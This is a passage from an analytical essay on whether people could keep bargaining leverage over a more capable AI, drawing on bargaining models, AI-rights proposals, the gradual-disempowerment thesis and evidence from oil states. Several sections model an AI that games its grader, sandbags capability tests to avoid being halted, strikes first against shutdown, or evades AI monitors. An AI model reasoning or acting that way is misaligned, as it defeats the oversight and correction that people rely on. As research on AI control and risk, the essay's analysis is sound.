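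Approval from real people would be harder to fake than a score, but people can approve only of what they see. Unlike the agents in Blau's study, people who relied on an AI far more capable than themselves would often have to approve whatever looked good. An AI that wanted only their approval would therefore have no reason to do more than make its work look good.

### Things valued because a person made them

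People value some things partly because another person made or did them. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues that this gives people a lasting advantage over AI, because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care very much about machines. If he is right, audiences will pay to hear a human pianist even when a machine plays better. The cost of computing limits the repairer's wages, but it would not limit the pianist's, because computing cannot supply a performance by a human.

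Altman's claim is about what people want, however, so it implies that the pianist has power over her audience, but not that she has any over an AI. Imagine a village of a hundred people who earn their living by selling one another concerts, haircuts and meals. They can pass the same money around for years. But if they also have to buy £50,000 of electricity a year from an AI-run company that has no use for anything they make, their money will run out. They need income from outside the village, such as dividends or a state pension, which their affection for one another can't provide.

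If they do have such an income, the company might hire the pianist to attract them as customers. It would need her only as a means to their money. If they lost their income, the company would no longer need her, no matter how much they still loved her playing.

Someone could in principle train an AI to share the audience's taste and value novels by human authors or conversation with people. This need would be unusually hard to escape, because no machine-made substitute would count, however good it was. But the o3 results suggest that the training could go wrong. A grader would have to reward the AI for preferring human work, and the AI might learn to value whatever the grader accepted as human.

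Even if the training succeeded, the AI might need only a few thousand novelists. It would have no reason to look after anyone else, and it might not have to let the novelists live freely, just as people who keep horses as companions still decide where the horses live and whether they breed.

### Dependence or alignment

These designed needs can create what Mohseni calls an exchange mutualism, a relationship in which both sides would still be better off if the AI gave no weight to people's good. For example, an AI that cared nothing for electricians could still have good reason to pay them for as long as it needed wiring. Mohseni distinguishes this from a care mutualism, in which both sides are better off only if the AI does give weight to people's good.

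The robot in the off-switch game has no such independent reason to consult people. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the first premise listed for these models is that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Without that objective, it would have no use for the person's answer. Its need for information therefore comes from alignment and can't replace it. The need may still help an AI with roughly the right aim avoid mistakes while it is learning.

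An AI could want human approval or human-made things without caring how people fare, and people could refuse to supply them, so these goals can create real dependence. But the AI would then have a reason to get them by the easiest means, whether flattery, forgery or captivity. A designer could rule these out by making the AI value only sincere, well-informed approval from people who are free to refuse it. Each of these conditions adds a requirement about how people are treated, so a designer who made the need reliably protect people would have specified much of what alignment means.

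A small part of alignment might still be much easier to build than the whole. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a few built-in values are enough to guarantee that an AI accepts correction in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. Such an AI would leave its off switch alone because of those values, so it need not become less restrained as it learns more about people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an AI that cares about respecting human preferences would probably care whether it had tried to evade an order that expresses them. It also argues that an AI that doesn't always do what people want is a long way from one that would cause a catastrophe after emphatic warnings not to.

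These are reasons to hope that even imperfect alignment could make an AI accept an order to stop, but they don't give people anything to bargain with. If training failed to instil the values, people could not make up for it by threatening to withhold their preferences, the way electricians can threaten to stop working.

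## A bargaining model of people and a more capable AI

An AI might treat people well because it needs them, because it cares about them, or for both reasons. Mohseni's bargaining model includes both motives, so it can show how much more the AI would have to care about people to make up for a given drop in its need for them.

In the model, people and an AI divide a stock of resources such as land, energy and machines. People live on their share, and the AI uses the rest to pursue its own goal, such as proving theorems. The AI achieves more if people help it, but they can help only if their share is large enough to feed, train and organise those who do the work. Even an AI that cared only about theorems would therefore have a reason to leave people some of the resources.

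Whether that counts as doing well depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the fishermen in a small harbour each earn £30,000 a year until a company arrives with large trawlers and offers them £18,000 to work on its boats. If they refused and kept fishing for themselves, they would earn only £15,000, because the trawlers take so much of the catch. They accept, which leaves them £3,000 better off than if they had refused but £12,000 worse off than if the company had never come.

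The £15,000 is the fishermen's disagreement point, which is what a side gets if bargaining fails. The £30,000 corresponds to the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off people were before AI. A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point. Blau measured dependence from a person's second-best option, which here is also the disagreement point, so his measure would include the £3,000 but not the £12,000.

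### What an indifferent AI would give up

Mohseni writes x for the share of resources that people get, so the AI gets 1 − x. The AI's capability, κ, is how much it achieves towards its goal per unit of resources when people help it. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of that output it could still produce without them, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Its alignment, α, is the weight it gives to people's welfare, and 1 − α is the weight it gives to its own goal.

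Take an indifferent AI, with α = 0. If it makes a deal that gives people x, it produces κ(1 − x). Without people it would have all the resources but would use them less well, and would produce κθ. It gains from the deal only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

So an AI that could produce 70 per cent as much alone as with a deal would give up at most 30 per cent of the resources. This limit doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. If the AI becomes a thousand times as capable, it gains a thousand times as much from the deal, but it would also produce a thousand times as much without one.

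People need a certain share of resources to be as well off as they were before AI. In his calculations, Mohseni sets their payoff at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share and s is how productive resources are in human hands. Each extra bit of resources adds less to this payoff than the last. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, which gives a baseline payoff of about 0.63. AI raises s, and if it makes resources ten times as productive, people reach the same payoff with a tenth of them.

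Trade can therefore keep people above their baseline only while 1 − θ is more than a tenth, which means independence (θ) must be below 0.9. If people needed more than a tenth to keep working at all, that larger share would set the limit, because they wouldn't work for less. The table shows the maximum people could get from an indifferent AI when s is 10.

| AI independence (θ) | Most the AI would give up (1 − θ) | People's payoff on those terms, compared with the pre-AI baseline |
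|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 157% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 137% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the fall in living standards comes at the end. While independence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, people lose more than half of the share they could ask for but hardly feel it, because they still have plenty. The exact figures depend on the curve Mohseni chose, but any curve on which extra resources matter less and less would have a similar shape. Living standards would therefore be a poor warning that people's position was weakening.

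People may also be able to damage the AI. Mohseni writes γ for the fraction of its full output that the AI would lose to such damage if relations broke down, and the most it would give up then rises to 1 − θ + γ. If people could destroy a tenth of its output by cutting cables and wrecking data centres, it would give up to an extra tenth to prevent this. Capability does matter here, because damage worth 10 units of output is a tenth of what an AI with a capability of 100 can produce, but only a hundredth if its capability is 1,000. An AI that puts up with people only because they can damage it would be better off without them.

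### Needed and still worse off

The table gives the best terms people could get. The terms they would actually get depend on bargaining power, which in this model includes patience, speed and the ability to stick to an offer. They also depend on δ, the fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people would lose if bargaining failed.

In one example, an AI needs people completely (θ = 0). Resources are ten times as productive as before, a twentieth of those resources is enough to keep people working, and people would lose half their baseline payoff in a breakdown. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it offers people that twentieth, which leaves them with 62 per cent of what they had before AI. They accept because refusing would leave them with 50 per cent.

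The AI would have given up almost everything rather than lose the people. In Emerson's terms, this means people have great power over it. But his equations do not determine who gives way in a standoff, and in this case the AI can hold out longer.

This result requires δ to be more than zero. If people could refuse and keep everything they used to have, even the toughest bargainer could not push them below their baseline. Force can make refusal worse than their old life, as it did for Weber's slaves. Their alternative to working was a whipping, so an owner could give them little more than the food and shelter they needed to keep working.

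Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. In 62.3 per cent of them, some share would have left people and an indifferent AI both better off than without each other. The two sides agreed on such a share in only 36.8 per cent of the combinations, and the AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities, but they show how often mutual need alone fails to produce such an agreement in the model.

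### How much alignment an independent AI would need

At full independence, an indifferent AI with nothing to fear gives people nothing. It has to care about them. Suppose again that people need a tenth of the resources. Leaving them a tenth costs the AI κ/10 of its goal output and raises their payoff from 0 to about 0.63. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κ/10.

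When κ is 10, the right-hand side is 1 − α, and alignment has to be at least 0.61. When κ is 100, each unit of resources contributes ten times as much to the AI's own goal, and the minimum alignment rises to 0.94.

| Capability (κ) | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

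The last column is higher because an AI that sets the terms alone stops giving once keeping the next bit would do more for its own goal. It gives the full tenth only if it prefers giving even the last part to keeping it, and that part helps people less than the first.

An alignment of 0.94 is the weight an AI places on human welfare relative to theorems, not the share of human values it has learned. The two have no natural common unit, so counting theorems in dozens would change the number. But for any fixed choice of units, the required weight moves towards 1 as the AI's capability grows, provided people's needs and the AI's goal behave as the model assumes.

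Alignment is less effective when part of the AI's care goes to something that only resembles human welfare. If half of its care went to people and half to a score unaffected by their welfare, a nominal alignment of 0.94 would have the effect of 0.89, which is too low for an AI with a capability of 100. The o3 experiments, in which a model came to favour its grader over the people the grader was meant to represent, suggest that an AI could realistically fall short in this way.

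### Promises from a growing power

The analysis so far treats each bargain separately, but people would be bargaining repeatedly with an AI whose position improves every year. This creates what political scientists call a commitment problem. James Fearon and Robert Powell used it to explain wars. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot convincingly promise to keep today's terms, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now.

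Suppose people get 60 under today's terms and the AI gets 40. If development continues, there will be 1,000 to divide, and the AI would be willing to promise people 100 of it. But by then it will be strong enough to offer them only 30, and nothing will make it keep its promise. If people can foresee this and can still stop development, they will stop it to keep their 60. Both sides then miss out on large gains, even though neither misunderstood the other.

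Mohseni works through a two-period example in which people can halt the change to a more capable AI after the first period. The example covers a grid of possible second periods with different levels of independence and bargaining power. If the AI is indifferent, people halt wastefully in 65 per cent of these cases. The share rises to 86 per cent when alignment is 0.8, because a fairly caring AI gives people a better deal in the first period, so they have more to lose, but still doesn't care enough to protect them in the second. The share falls to 43 per cent when alignment is 0.99 and to zero when it is 0.998.

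A device that bound the AI to its promise would also solve the problem, but it would have to work even on an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced it. People and the AI would also have to bargain over the device's terms, so people would do better to settle them while they could still threaten to halt.

People also have to know when halting is worthwhile. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to do badly on tests. Say it values continuing at 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of being caught. It will then hide its abilities as long as hiding costs it less than 70. This holds for aligned AIs as well, if they value continuing, so even a proven case of concealment would not show that an AI had bad aims. (It would still be a good reason to distrust the tests.)

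### Trade under law

Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think the law could make peace worth keeping for both sides. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. The owner has a strong reason to shut down or retrain a system that spends computing on its own goals, and the police and courts would support the owner. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as follows, counting shutdown and retraining as attacks.

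| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could each have had 3,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and the dilemma depends only on their ranking.

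A contract not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to hear the case. A right not to be switched off is only slightly better. People give something up by granting it, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it, especially if they saw the AI growing stronger and wanted to act before it was too late. The right is also fragile, because if a one-sided attack earned 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could no longer concede enough to satisfy the AI and still prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone.

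Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then earn computing time by designing a vaccine, for example, and keep what it earned. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides slightly richer. In their model, every exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized.

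This removes the prisoner's dilemma, but mutual attack remains a possible outcome. If an AI expects people to attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by offering to trade. People and the AI would have to trust each other enough to start trading, and Salib and Goldstein see law as a way to coordinate the two sides' expectations.

They also leave out discounting because, they say, it would generally just mean more exchanges before trade came out ahead. This understates the effect of discounting. If there were a one in a thousand chance after each exchange that trade would end for good, the expected total from trade would be 3,000, and seizing 5,000 would be better however patient the two sides were. Trade could well end if the AI is learning to do without people.

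Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if human labour becomes worthless to AI. They expect comparative advantage to keep it valuable for a long time, unless AI is short of the energy that people also need to live. They also exclude AIs so powerful that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Mohseni objects that the gains from trade shrink towards zero as independence rises. With Salib and Goldstein's numbers, if each exchange were worth 0.3 instead of 3, it would take 16,667 exchanges to match the same 5,000.

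Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, however, the people had similar abilities and could expect to remain useful to each other.

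The proposal therefore looks most useful for the period when AIs are strong enough to resist people but still need them. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves or to copy themselves without oversight, partly because people who expected to lose power suddenly would be less willing to honour AIs' other rights.

### Goals that never run out

The alignment figures near 1 depend on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as an AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources keeps growing relative to the unit's value to people at their baseline. An AI whose goal was to prove theorems could fit this premise, because there are always more to prove. But an AI whose goal was to run one museum perfectly would soon have all the resources it could use, and could leave the rest to people with little loss to that goal.

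Mohseni ran all the parameter combinations again with a goal whose value does not grow with capability. None then required an alignment of 0.9 or more, compared with about 42 per cent before. Where people's position was worst, with the AI's independence, its bargaining power and people's losses from conflict all high, the median alignment needed fell from 0.98 to 0.51. So an AI with a limited goal needs much less alignment, but one that does not care about people at all would still usually fail those in the worst position.

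People might also come to need fewer resources. If an AI with a capability of 100 made resources 100 times as productive in human hands, people would need only a hundredth as much, and the minimum alignment would stay at 0.61. It would stay there at any capability, as long as productivity rose with capability. Mohseni doubts that it would, since people need some land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far.

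The premise of insatiable goals seems plausible for an AI with an open-ended aim and no reason to stop. But the bargaining model can't show whether training will produce such goals.

### Many AIs

Treating all AI systems as one party could make people's prospects look worse than they are. If several AIs competed for people's help, they would bid up the price. They would stop at 1 − θ, however, because beyond that the winner would do better alone. Competition can get people the full value of their help, but it can't make the help more valuable. (When several groups of people can supply the same help, competition works against them.)

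Salib and Goldstein also model AI as a single player and think this may not simplify much. Millions of copies of one system could share the same goals and coordinate well enough to act as one. The first company to build such a system might also attract investment that would otherwise have funded rivals.

There is a further danger if some AIs care about people and others are indifferent. Suppose caring AIs leave people a tenth of what they control, indifferent ones leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. The indifferent kind will spread unless something punishes it. If monitors catch 30 per cent of indifferent AIs and take half of what each caught AI has, indifferent AIs lose 15 per cent on average, more than the 10 per cent they keep by leaving people nothing. If monitors catch only 10 per cent, the average loss falls to 5 per cent and the indifferent AIs spread.

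If the monitors are AIs from the same population, the outcome depends on how many AIs are already indifferent. With a starting detection rate of 30 per cent, indifferent AIs die out if they make up less than a third of the population. If they make up more, they take over because too few honest monitors remain.

Developers could prevent this by retiring bad systems and copying good ones, much as farmers choose which animals to breed, and Mohseni counts that as a penalty too. So the assumption that AIs grow by keeping resources is less reliable while people still choose which systems to run, and becomes more realistic as AIs take over that choice.

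### Whether independence must rise

Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that capable AIs will be independent, on the grounds that AI will learn to do all human work and robots will take over the supply chain for computing. If useful new tasks for people kept appearing, independence might stop short of the point where trade fails. Even if it reaches that point, Cotra and Lee's disagreement about robots shows how uncertain the timing is. An AI could be brilliant at computer work for decades and still need electricians, and while it did, the condition for trade would be the same as for a much less capable one.

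Less obviously, most of the results in effect assume that people could not defend any resources against the AI if talks failed. Mohseni sets the AI's losses from conflict at zero and gives it the output it would have with all the world's resources. If people could defend a tenth of those resources, a fully independent AI would have only nine-tenths after a breakdown, so it would lose nothing by leaving people their tenth in a peaceful agreement. If resources were ten times as productive, that tenth would be just enough to keep people at their baseline.

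So an independent AI's lack of care would be less dangerous if people could keep what they already had. Mohseni allows for this through γ, but expects people's ability to impose costs to shrink as AI improves. That is probably right about sabotage with today's weapons, but less clear for defence, since people would have AI's help with that too, at least from systems on their side.

### Barnett's objection

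Matthew Barnett thinks an AI that no longer needed people would also have little reason to harm them. His essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) supports legal rights for AIs on much the same grounds as Salib and Goldstein. It argues that an AI of roughly human ability that wanted only more paperclips would do better to earn money and buy them than to steal them and risk being switched off. In the discussion below the essay, Barnett extends the argument to AIs that have surpassed people. He argues that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less important. For example, hunter-gatherers don't threaten anyone's plans in a modern city, so nobody there has a reason to act against them.

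Barnett anticipates the reply that people might be more like wild animals, which we kill without meaning to when we clear a forest. He thinks people differ from animals because they can negotiate and make agreements, and because they might enhance their own abilities to keep up. AIs might also adopt a norm against harming weaker parties, since even the strongest AI could later be surpassed. Even if AIs used threats to get their way, he expects the economy to grow so much that people could still have a comfortable retirement and be no worse off than without AI.

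Steven Byrnes, replying in the same discussion, thinks this relies too heavily on how people behave. Most people care about norms for their own sake and take some trouble to punish the few who break them. A norm would be much less stable if hardly anyone cared about it. If AIs were indifferent to people, they could all gain by agreeing to take what people owned. Both sides would always prefer some bargain to fighting, but Byrnes points out that the bargain might amount to extortion, with terms that got worse for people as the AIs stood to lose less by fighting.

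This is the fishermen's problem again. Barnett is right that a bargain is usually better than a war, but people could agree to one and still be far below their baseline.

Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's objection. If an AI can get everything it wants without touching what people have, then δ is zero and people keep their baseline, even if the AI neither trades with them nor cares about them. They lose it only if the AI wants something they have. The AI could get that without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

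The example of hunter-gatherers seems to support Mohseni's argument more than Barnett's. So few hunter-gatherers remain partly because farmers wanted their land, and farmers could take it without seeing them as a threat. Barnett's argument works for an AI with modest wants, or one that finds what it needs away from Earth and has no use for what is here, but it offers little reassurance about an AI that can always use more resources.

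Another of Mohseni's results assumes that people value being able to correct the AI as well as having things to consume. The AI then has to care about people enough to let them correct it. The alignment this requires doesn't grow with the AI's capability, but it does grow with how well correction works, because effective correction is a bigger threat to the AI's goal. Suppose people give control half of the weight, no amount of consumption would make up for losing all control, and the AI has all the bargaining power and is achieving its goal fully. The minimum alignment needed is then 0.5 if full control lets people correct the AI half the time, and 0.64 if it lets them correct it nine times in ten. So even an AI with a limited goal would need some alignment before people could both live well and keep some control over it.

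### Mitochondria

Many very unequal species form lasting partnerships, which biologists call mutualisms when both benefit. Biologists compare how each species does with and without the other, just as Mohseni compares people with AI to people before it. Partners often discourage cheating by withholding something. Legumes, for example, withhold resources from root bacteria that fail to supply nitrogen. Such partnerships often break down when one side stops needing the other.

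Mitochondria look like an encouraging exception. They supply energy in animal and plant cells and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They are tiny compared with their hosts, yet they have lasted for well over a billion years. Perhaps people could survive within an AI civilisation in a similar way.

Mohseni replies that hosts keep mitochondria because they still need what mitochondria do. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do the essential work and lost its mitochondria altogether. Similarly, American farms gave up most of their horses once tractors could do the work.

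Most mitochondrial genes have also moved into the nucleus of the host cell, which gives the host control over them. Domestic animals are in a similar position. Sheep are far more numerous than they would be without farmers, which a biologist would count as great success, but the farmer decides which of them breed and when they die.

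## Who would hold leverage over AI, and how it could be kept

A farmer needs a flock of sheep but can do without any particular sheep, and an AI might need people in the same way. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy an input from any of several similar groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however vital the input is.

Suppose an AI company needs river water to cool its machines, and any one of three towns could supply all of it. Households in the towns earned £30,000 a year before AI but now earn £20,000, because the company has taken over much of their trade. Rather than go without water, the company would pay enough to raise one town's households to £80,000. But if one town asks for enough to bring its households to £50,000, another will accept enough to reach £45,000, and they will undercut each other until the winner's households end up with about £20,000.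 If the towns would have different incomes without a deal, say £18,000, £20,000 and £23,000, the poorest can win by asking for slightly less than £20,000, which is still far below what its households used to earn.

This argument assumes that a single town can supply everything the company needs. If the company needed all three rivers, the towns couldn't undercut each other. Electricians who build data centres are closer to this second case in 2026, because there are too few of them to meet demand. A worker who turns valves on instructions from an earpiece is closer to the first case, in which rivals can offer to do the same work for less.

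Mohseni concludes that leverage requires a chokepoint, a needed input controlled by one party or by a coalition that nobody can undercut. Advanced chip makers have something like a chokepoint, and so do governments that can block chip exports. AI might therefore need people for a long time, but that need might protect only chip makers, data centre owners, or a few governments.

Mohseni illustrates this with a calculation in which 5 per cent of the population controls the computing and supply chain that an AI depends on. Even if the AI cares nothing for people, this elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI could produce 92 per cent of its output alone. When the AI could produce half its output alone, the other 95 per cent stay above their baseline only if its alignment is at least 0.81. The average for the whole population stays above the baseline at an alignment of only 0.73, so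 at 0.75 people would be better off on average than before AI, but most would be worse off.

The gap is this large because Mohseni assumes that the majority bargain less effectively than the elite and lose more if talks fail. When he gives the majority the elite's figures for both, they need no alignment at that level of independence. One reason to expect the majority to bargain badly is that they are easy to replace, but if they could organise, they might do much better than the example suggests.

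If AI remains a tool with no aims of its own, people bargain with its owners rather than with the AI, and how well they do depends on whether those owners need them or care about them.

### What a government needs from its citizens

People most often count on governments to restrain powerful owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them, and that AI could end that need without anyone planning a takeover.

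A government needs people to work in its economy and offices, pay taxes and serve in its army. Most people pay their taxes without the police having to make them, and taxes would be much harder to collect if they stopped. The need for skilled workers gave governments a reason to build schools, and the need for motivated soldiers gave them a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Those people have families in the population they watch, and they may refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the dictator.

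Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this pressure from deliberate control, such as voting or a consumer boycott. They think it may matter more than elections, and that we overlook it because no large society has ever been without it. If AI did the work, earned the taxable profits and ran the police, a government could still hold elections, but it would have much less to fear from ignoring the results.

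In Emerson's terms, citizens' power over a government equals the government's dependence on them, and AI would reduce that dependence in several ways at once. But dependence has often failed to protect people. The Jim Crow South's economy relied on Black workers, yet Southern legislatures passed laws that kept them poor. Dependence is a more convincing explanation for why governments don't treat most of their citizens very badly than for why they treat them well.

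Paying people an income from AI profits would replace their wages but not their leverage over the government. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the government for money, instead of the government depending on their taxes. People with no other income would be in a weak position to put pressure on it.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax that could fund such payments. It would be a percentage of the price of AI services, charged where the customer uses them, so countries without data centres would collect revenue too. The companies that rent out computing would check how much AI each customer had used, since AI developers have a reason to under-report it. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after people. The timing matters more than the design, because a later government that didn't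 need its citizens could keep the tax and stop the payments.

### Evidence from oil-funded states

Some governments already rely on income that takes few of their citizens to produce, usually from oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. If governments listen to citizens because they need their taxes and work, oil income should make them listen less.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) and controlled for income, religion and how democratic the state had been five years earlier. Relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many more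 people and brings the state less money.

Ross also tested explanations for oil's effect on democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic. Controlling for this made the effect of oil 17 per cent smaller, and controlling for military spending made it 6 per cent smaller. These results are consistent with governments using oil money to avoid taxing their people and to arm themselves against them, but the two measures leave most of the effect unexplained. Ross called the tests of causes suggestive, partly because many states had missing data.

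A more serious problem is that oil states differ from other states in many ways that are hard to measure. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later used records going back to 1800 and concluded that there was no resource curse.

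Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that their conclusion might hold for the period before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the oil profit. A pronounced effect appeared from about 1980, once governments had captured that profit for themselves. Lall reached the same conclusion after using statistical methods to fill in the missing data. Power-dependence theory would predict this, since oil frees a government from its taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But critics could fairly say that Andersen and Ross found the dividing line after seeing the data.

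Researchers still disagree about whether oil income hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect using three measures of democracy and several methods. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democratic despite being major oil producers. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and claimed robust evidence for the narrower conclusion that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

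The best evidence may come from countries whose oil was running out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 producers whose output fell for at least ten years after a peak. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. Some of that could reflect a worldwide trend, but their democracy scores also rose relative to the trend among oil producers, by about 9 points on a 100-point scale after fifteen years. For countries that peaked after 1980, the rise was about 13 points. There was no such rise before the peak.

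Government revenue fell soon after production did, and pro-democracy protests and competitive elections increased. State violence did not rise in response. Andersen and colleagues infer that these governments were either unable or unwilling to crack down. An automated police force could make a government's inability to crack down much less likely.

The oil evidence gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, mainly for countries that were already authoritarian, but it is reassuring for rich democracies. Ross found that oil did more damage to democracy in poor countries. A discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country with an income of $800 per person by nearly a full point, but would lower the score of a country with $8,000 per person by only 0.16. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

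But Norway still depended on its people's work for most of its economy. Fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of the economy in 1995, compared with 46 per cent for Kuwait, and even Kuwait needed soldiers and clerks. No government has yet been able to do without people altogether, so we can learn from the oil states which way AI income might push a government, but not how far.

### Wanting less and keeping skills

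People who depend on AI could use any of Emerson's four balancing operations: want less of what it supplies, find other suppliers, increase its need for what they offer, or act together.

It is harder to want less from AI when everyone else wants more from it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the likely position of someone who refuses AI to going to court without a lawyer, which is legal and may work for simple matters, but the court system increasingly assumes that people have one.

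Keeping skills is usually more practical. It counts as preserving an alternative, because people who can still do a job themselves lose less if the AI becomes unavailable or its owner raises the price. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) measured what can happen when skills are not kept up. It followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. A few months afterwards, when they examined patients without it, the figure was 22.4 per cent.

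The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall. But if the tool was responsible, the doctors came to depend on it more, even if it never improved, because their alternative to using it had got worse.

A hospital could have its doctors work without AI one day a week to keep up their skills. This would cost money, and the doctors might miss growths that the AI would have caught. A hospital that skips the practice will look cheaper and safer until the AI fails. Students face a similar choice when they decide what to learn. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for work that AI seems likely to take over, which would make that work depend on AI sooner.

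Even perfect practice would not let people catch up with an AI that keeps improving. But practice would keep them from getting worse at managing without the AI, which matters because a bargain guarantees them nothing better than what they could achieve on their own.

### Using another supplier

In 2026, people who dislike one AI company can usually switch to another. They can also use open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. The best of these have usually been some months behind the best closed models.

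Suppose the gap is three months. If the leading companies all cut off a customer in December, the customer could switch to a model roughly as good as the best one available in early September. A firm that uses AI to answer letters would lose little, so the companies would have little power over it. For a government defending its networks against an attacker with the newest model, three months might matter a great deal.

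A customer who switches AI systems would also lose whatever the old one had learned about them, which makes it harder to replace, much as a trained research assistant is. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to AI systems that keep years of conversations their users have mostly forgotten. In one of their examples, a customer contests a refused loan, and the company quotes old conversations that the customer has no record of. Dorri and Zwick want people to be able to see and delete these records, and they point to legal rights to move data elsewhere as a safeguard. They offer no data on how much these measures would help. Deleting the records would also make the assistant less useful, since part of its value comes from remembering.

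Open-weight models have a different drawback. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can't cut customers off from it, but for the same reason nobody can recall it or shut it down if it turns out to be dangerous.

A second AI lets people leave a company that charges too much, but it doesn't reduce their dependence on AI in general. If all the systems had similar aims, or began cooperating, switching between them would help no more than asking a second tobacco mechanic for a quicker repair.

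### Making AI need people's consent

People could also try to make AI need them more. Developers could train an AI to want human approval, though it might learn to please its grader instead. Laws could require a doctor's signature on every prescription or a human judge in every trial, so that the AI would need a person even if that person didn't improve the decision.

Requiring a doctor's signature causes delay, and perhaps worse decisions. It may also offer little protection. If any doctor's signature will do, a company can send its prescriptions to whichever doctor signs fastest and asks the fewest questions, which leaves the doctors in the same position as the three towns. A professional body that could strike off careless signers would have more leverage than any of its members, as would the legislature, which could abolish the requirement.

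Mohseni raises a further difficulty for any protection that rests on law. Courts can protect a weak party by penalizing a strong one for breaking the rules. Once people have no leverage of their own, something else has to enforce the rules against the AI. That would be either another AI, which would itself have to care about people, or a constraint built into the first one, which is a kind of alignment.

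### Acting together

The three towns would do much better if they bargained together. The company would pay enough to raise one town's households by £60,000 each. Split equally among three towns of the same size, that is £20,000 per household, which brings every household to £40,000, more than it had before AI. But any town could then privately offer the company its water for enough to bring its own households to £45,000. Those households would each gain £5,000, and the company would pay far less. The coalition lasts only if it can detect and punish such offers.

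Some American towns and cities have turned data centres away without a coalition. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. Few such opponents are trying to gain leverage over AI, but they may gain some anyway, because AI runs in data centres that need permits to be built.

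A single town's refusal mostly moves the data centre elsewhere, and the town gives up construction work and tax revenue. If most towns refused, the few willing ones would control the sites developers need and could demand a lot in return, but they might be content with a new school and lower bills. Refusals in one country also do little to stop data centres in another.

Chips are a better chokepoint because few companies can make the advanced ones. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. A developer that can't get enough of these chips has to train smaller models or spend longer on training.

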